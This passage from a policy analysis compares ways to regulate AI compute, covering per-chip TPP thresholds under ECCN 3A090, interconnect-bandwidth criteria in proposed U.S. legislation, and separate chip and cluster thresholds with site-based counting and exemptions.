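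A rule that adds up TPP across chips needs a minimum TPP per chip, though, or it would count every phone. ECCN 3A090 starts at a TPP of 1,600, so a buyer could match the rack's total with 891 chips that have a TPP of 1,280 each, and none of them would be covered.

The policy also treats the university the same as the laboratory with the rack. That may be acceptable for exports, where a buyer could move the cards into servers after delivery. But a domestic rule on clusters that did the same would burden many people who cannot train a large model.

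### A bandwidth test that includes internal links

The case for counting internal links is that software benefits from bandwidth wherever the link runs. *Wafer-scale Computing* cites experiments that raised the bandwidth between dies to as much as 1 TB/s and found that programs spent less time waiting for data. If a rule counts this bandwidth between two packages but not between two dies in one package, a manufacturer can lower the counted bandwidth by putting both dies in one package, and the machine will be just as useful for training.

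None of the proposals described here asks for exactly this test. The closest is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill that six senators from both parties introduced on April 30, 2026. It would cover a data-center chip that meets any one of several criteria:

- arithmetic thresholds like those in 3A090;
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more;
- DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more;
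- a sum of the two bandwidths of 1,700 GB/s or more.

A text of the GAIN AI Act published by the Senate Banking Committee contains the same numbers.

Since meeting one criterion is enough, slowing a fast chip's links would not exempt it. The bill would cover an H800 or a WSE-3 because of its TPP, however little bandwidth it had at its edge. This fixes the main flaw of the 2022 rule without counting internal links.

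But the bill does not define interconnect bandwidth, although it takes definitions of TPP and performance density from 3A090. It therefore leaves open whether a connection between two dies in one package counts. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that exporters already report an interconnect figure when they apply for licenses to export to China, but that figure excludes links within the package.

Including internal links would raise a deeper problem, because almost every modern processor would then exceed the bandwidth threshold. Any large die has several terabytes per second of wiring across its middle. The rule would need a threshold on arithmetic throughput to exempt small chips, and that threshold would decide nearly every case. The rule would still require a figure for bandwidth inside the component, which only the manufacturer can measure.

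Bandwidth between components does add information, but a fixed limit per chip is a poor way to use it. Suppose each of the 891 small chips has 600 GB/s of links and 1,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Each chip is below all of the bill's numerical limits, so those limits would not stop the system, even though its chips together have 534,600 GB/s of links, eight times as much as the 72 GPUs in the rack. The system would need many switches and a lot of power, which would discourage most buyers. Officials might also use the bill's clause on products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those under 3A090.

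### Separate thresholds for chips and systems

The third policy sets one threshold for the chips a government tracks or licenses and another for the assembled systems it restricts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the best-known argument for limiting the system instead of denying buyers chips altogether, but leaves the right bandwidth limit to further research. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests capping the total bandwidth between connected chips as an alternative to capping their number.

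Scher and colleagues combine the two levels. Besides limiting clusters, their draft treaty asks countries to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that buyers could not secretly build a cluster from chips bought separately.

In the example, a chip threshold would let a government know where the 72 GPUs went, and a system threshold based on connections would then restrict every arrangement except the workstations. The system threshold would also cover the 891 small chips, which escape any rule applied to each chip separately. This is the strongest argument for the policy, since dividing a system into smaller chips does not change its total.

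Enforcement is harder because a system can change after the sale. A commenter on the 2022 export rule called the US supercomputer threshold a "moving target" because an owner in China could buy a computer below it and later add parts from other suppliers without the exporter ever finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that exporters need only assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, and that it would keep adding known supercomputer operators to its list of restricted companies. Neither measure would detect an upgrade the owner kept secret. To enforce a system threshold, a government would therefore have to impose duties on the owner and inspect the system repeatedly, which it can do at home or through a treaty but not easily through export rules alone.

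*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that inspectors may be unable to detect when a developer splits one training task among several groups of chips. A system threshold based on fast links would miss such a run. Records of chip sales would at least show that one developer controlled all the groups.

### Choosing among the policies

All three policies need a measure of arithmetic performance, because a weak system can have links as fast as a powerful one's. They differ in what they add to that measure, and the best addition depends on when the government acts.

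For exports, a limit on arithmetic performance alone is better than one that also tests interconnect. The seller does not control how the buyer will connect the chips, and the response to the 2022 rule showed that a manufacturer can easily adjust link speed. Adding up all shipments to one buyer would help with chips that are individually too slow to need a license, but it would require a threshold below 1,600 for data-center products.

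For clusters, separate thresholds are better, starting with a count by site and allowing a possible exemption for low bandwidth. The owner would first count all the AI chips at a site and at any other site connected to it by a fast link. An owner above the limit could then seek an exemption by showing that the chips form smaller groups with little bandwidth between them. The university would submit its network plan, which shows 2.5 GB/s for each workstation, and would be exempt until it upgraded the network. The cloud company could not claim the exemption for its nine servers, nor could the owner of a wafer, because the wafer can't be divided into such groups.

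Under this order, the person who has the difficult evidence would have to provide it. An owner who could not explain the wiring would remain covered, which reverses the incentive of the 2022 rule, where a missing or ambiguous definition of a link favored the company that wanted to avoid control.
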